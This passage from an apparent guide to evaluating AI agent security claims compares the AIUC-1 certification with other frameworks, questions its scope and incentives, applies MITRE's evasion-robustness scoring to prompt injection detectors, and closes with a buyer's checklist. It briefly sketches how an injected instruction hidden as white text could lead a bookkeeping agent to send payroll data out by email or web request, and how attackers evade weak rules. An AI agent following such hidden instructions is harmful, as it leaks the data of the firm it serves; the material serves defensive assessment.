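*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI RMF and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI. Of the four, only AIUC-1 requires a product to reach set scores in standardised tests. The paper compares this to asking how far a car travels before it stops, rather than whether it has brakes. Three of the authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, as the paper discloses. The distinction between having a control and testing how well it works is still sound, and it also applies within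 AIUC-1. According to an unofficial summary by Open Cybersecurity, requirement B002 covers monitoring for injection patterns and updating the rules quarterly. A firm with poor rules might meet B002, but requirement B001, which covers quarterly testing by outsiders, is more likely to reveal that the rules are poor.

Public announcements may omit the number of attacks that succeeded, which is the most useful figure. UiPath, an automation company, announced that its agents had earned the certificate after evaluators ran more than 2,000 scenarios. It named the products but didn't give this number. UiPath also helped write the standard as a "Founding Technical Contributor". A buyer should ask for the results by type of attack, including those from the latest quarterly test.

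The AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent within a scope that the agent's vendor chooses. As Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one. If AIUC tested an agent that could only read mail, the results are weak evidence about a customer's version that can also send mail. The certificate also doesn't rate separate detectors, so the maker of a detector that helped an agent pass couldn't claim that the detector is certified.

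In May 2026, OWASP published a two-way crosswalk between its ten agentic risks and AIUC-1. According to the page that introduces it, OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), the crosswalk identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, containment while the agent runs, and proof of where components came from. This is a good use of mapping, because comparing two texts is a sound way to find what one of them lacks. The findings also mean that an agent could meet every requirement in the edition OWASP mapped and still have received little scrutiny on, say, ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse). AIUC revises its standard quarterly, so later editions may have closed some of the gaps.

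The main objection concerns AIUC's incentives, because it writes the standard, helps companies prepare, tests them, certifies them and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, and the company under audit chooses which one to hire. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC a reason to test properly, but the strength of that reason depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear itself.

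More outside supervision may follow. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs the widely used SOC 2 reports on service companies, has partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification. For now, a certificate with published results would be much better evidence than a framework label, but a buyer should still find out who ran the tests and who paid for them.

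### How hard a detection is to evade

Recall measures how a detector performed in past tests, but a buyer also wants to know how easily attackers can evade it. *Summiting the Pyramid*, a method first released by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense in 2023, scores detections of conventional intrusions by how hard they are to evade.

The method rates each rule by what an attacker would have to change to avoid it. At the lowest of its five levels, the rule depends on something temporary, such as a file name or an internet address. At the second, it depends on a tool the attacker brings, and at the third on a tool already present on the computer. At the fourth, it depends on behaviour that some ways of carrying out a technique share, and at the fifth on behaviour that the technique can't do without. A separate score reflects where the data comes from, because an attacker can tamper with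 an application's own log more easily than with records from the kernel.

NetSPI describes a related idea from the researcher Jared Atkinson, which is to detect the traces a technique leaves no matter how someone carries it out. This would catch every procedure at once. NetSPI acknowledges that it isn't always possible, and that defenders must then test many procedures and estimate coverage from the results. NetSPI sells this kind of testing, but its advice follows from the difficulty of detecting every procedure at once.

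MITRE designed its scores for computer and network logs, and no one seems to have published a score for a prompt injection detector. One could still apply the reasoning to the bookkeeper's agent. A rule for white text would rank near the bottom, since the attacker can easily hide the text another way. A rule for emails that carry payroll data outside the firm would rank higher, because it works however the attacker worded the instruction. The attacker could still send the data through a web request, so a rule covering every route out of the firm would rank higher still.

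Prompt injection itself may have no equivalent of the top level. An attacker can use any wording that gets the model to comply, so successful messages may have no detectable feature in common. If so, robust detection has to concentrate on what the agent does next. A rule that detects those actions may also flag legitimate ones, such as the monthly email to the firm's accountant, so a high robustness score doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate.

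An analyst assigns these robustness scores by studying the rule, without having to run an attack. They are still better evidence than a framework label, because two rules with the same label can get different scores. In an assurance case, a robustness score would support the argument that recall will hold up when attackers adapt, but the vendor would still need a test to measure recall.

### What to ask for

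A vendor with a real assurance case should be able to meet most of the requests below with documents it already has. A buyer with time for only one request should ask for the full test report, which will either contain many of the other items or show that they are missing.

| Ask for | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The full title and version of every framework cited | A label such as LLM06 has changed its meaning |
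| The type of each mapping and the reason for it | "Related to" passes for "detects" |
| The agent, its tools and the data the detector reads | The attack arrives through a channel the detector can't observe |
| The detector's version, threshold and operating mode in each test | The vendor combines recall from one setting with a false-positive rate from another |
| Recall for each procedure, with the number of attacks | A good average hides a procedure that usually gets through |
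| The false-positive rate on data like the buyer's own, with the number of harmless samples | Staff receive too many false alerts and stop reading them |
| Results against attackers who know the detector and can try repeatedly | The detector recognises only published attacks |
| Who wrote the attacks, who ran the test and who paid for it | The developers had already seen the attacks, or the tester had a reason to be lenient |
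| The test date, and every change to the agent or detector since | The results describe a system that no longer exists |
| The scope of any certificate, and the latest retest results | The certificate covers another product or an older configuration |
| A record of what staff did about alerts during an unannounced test | The detector works, but nobody stops the attack |
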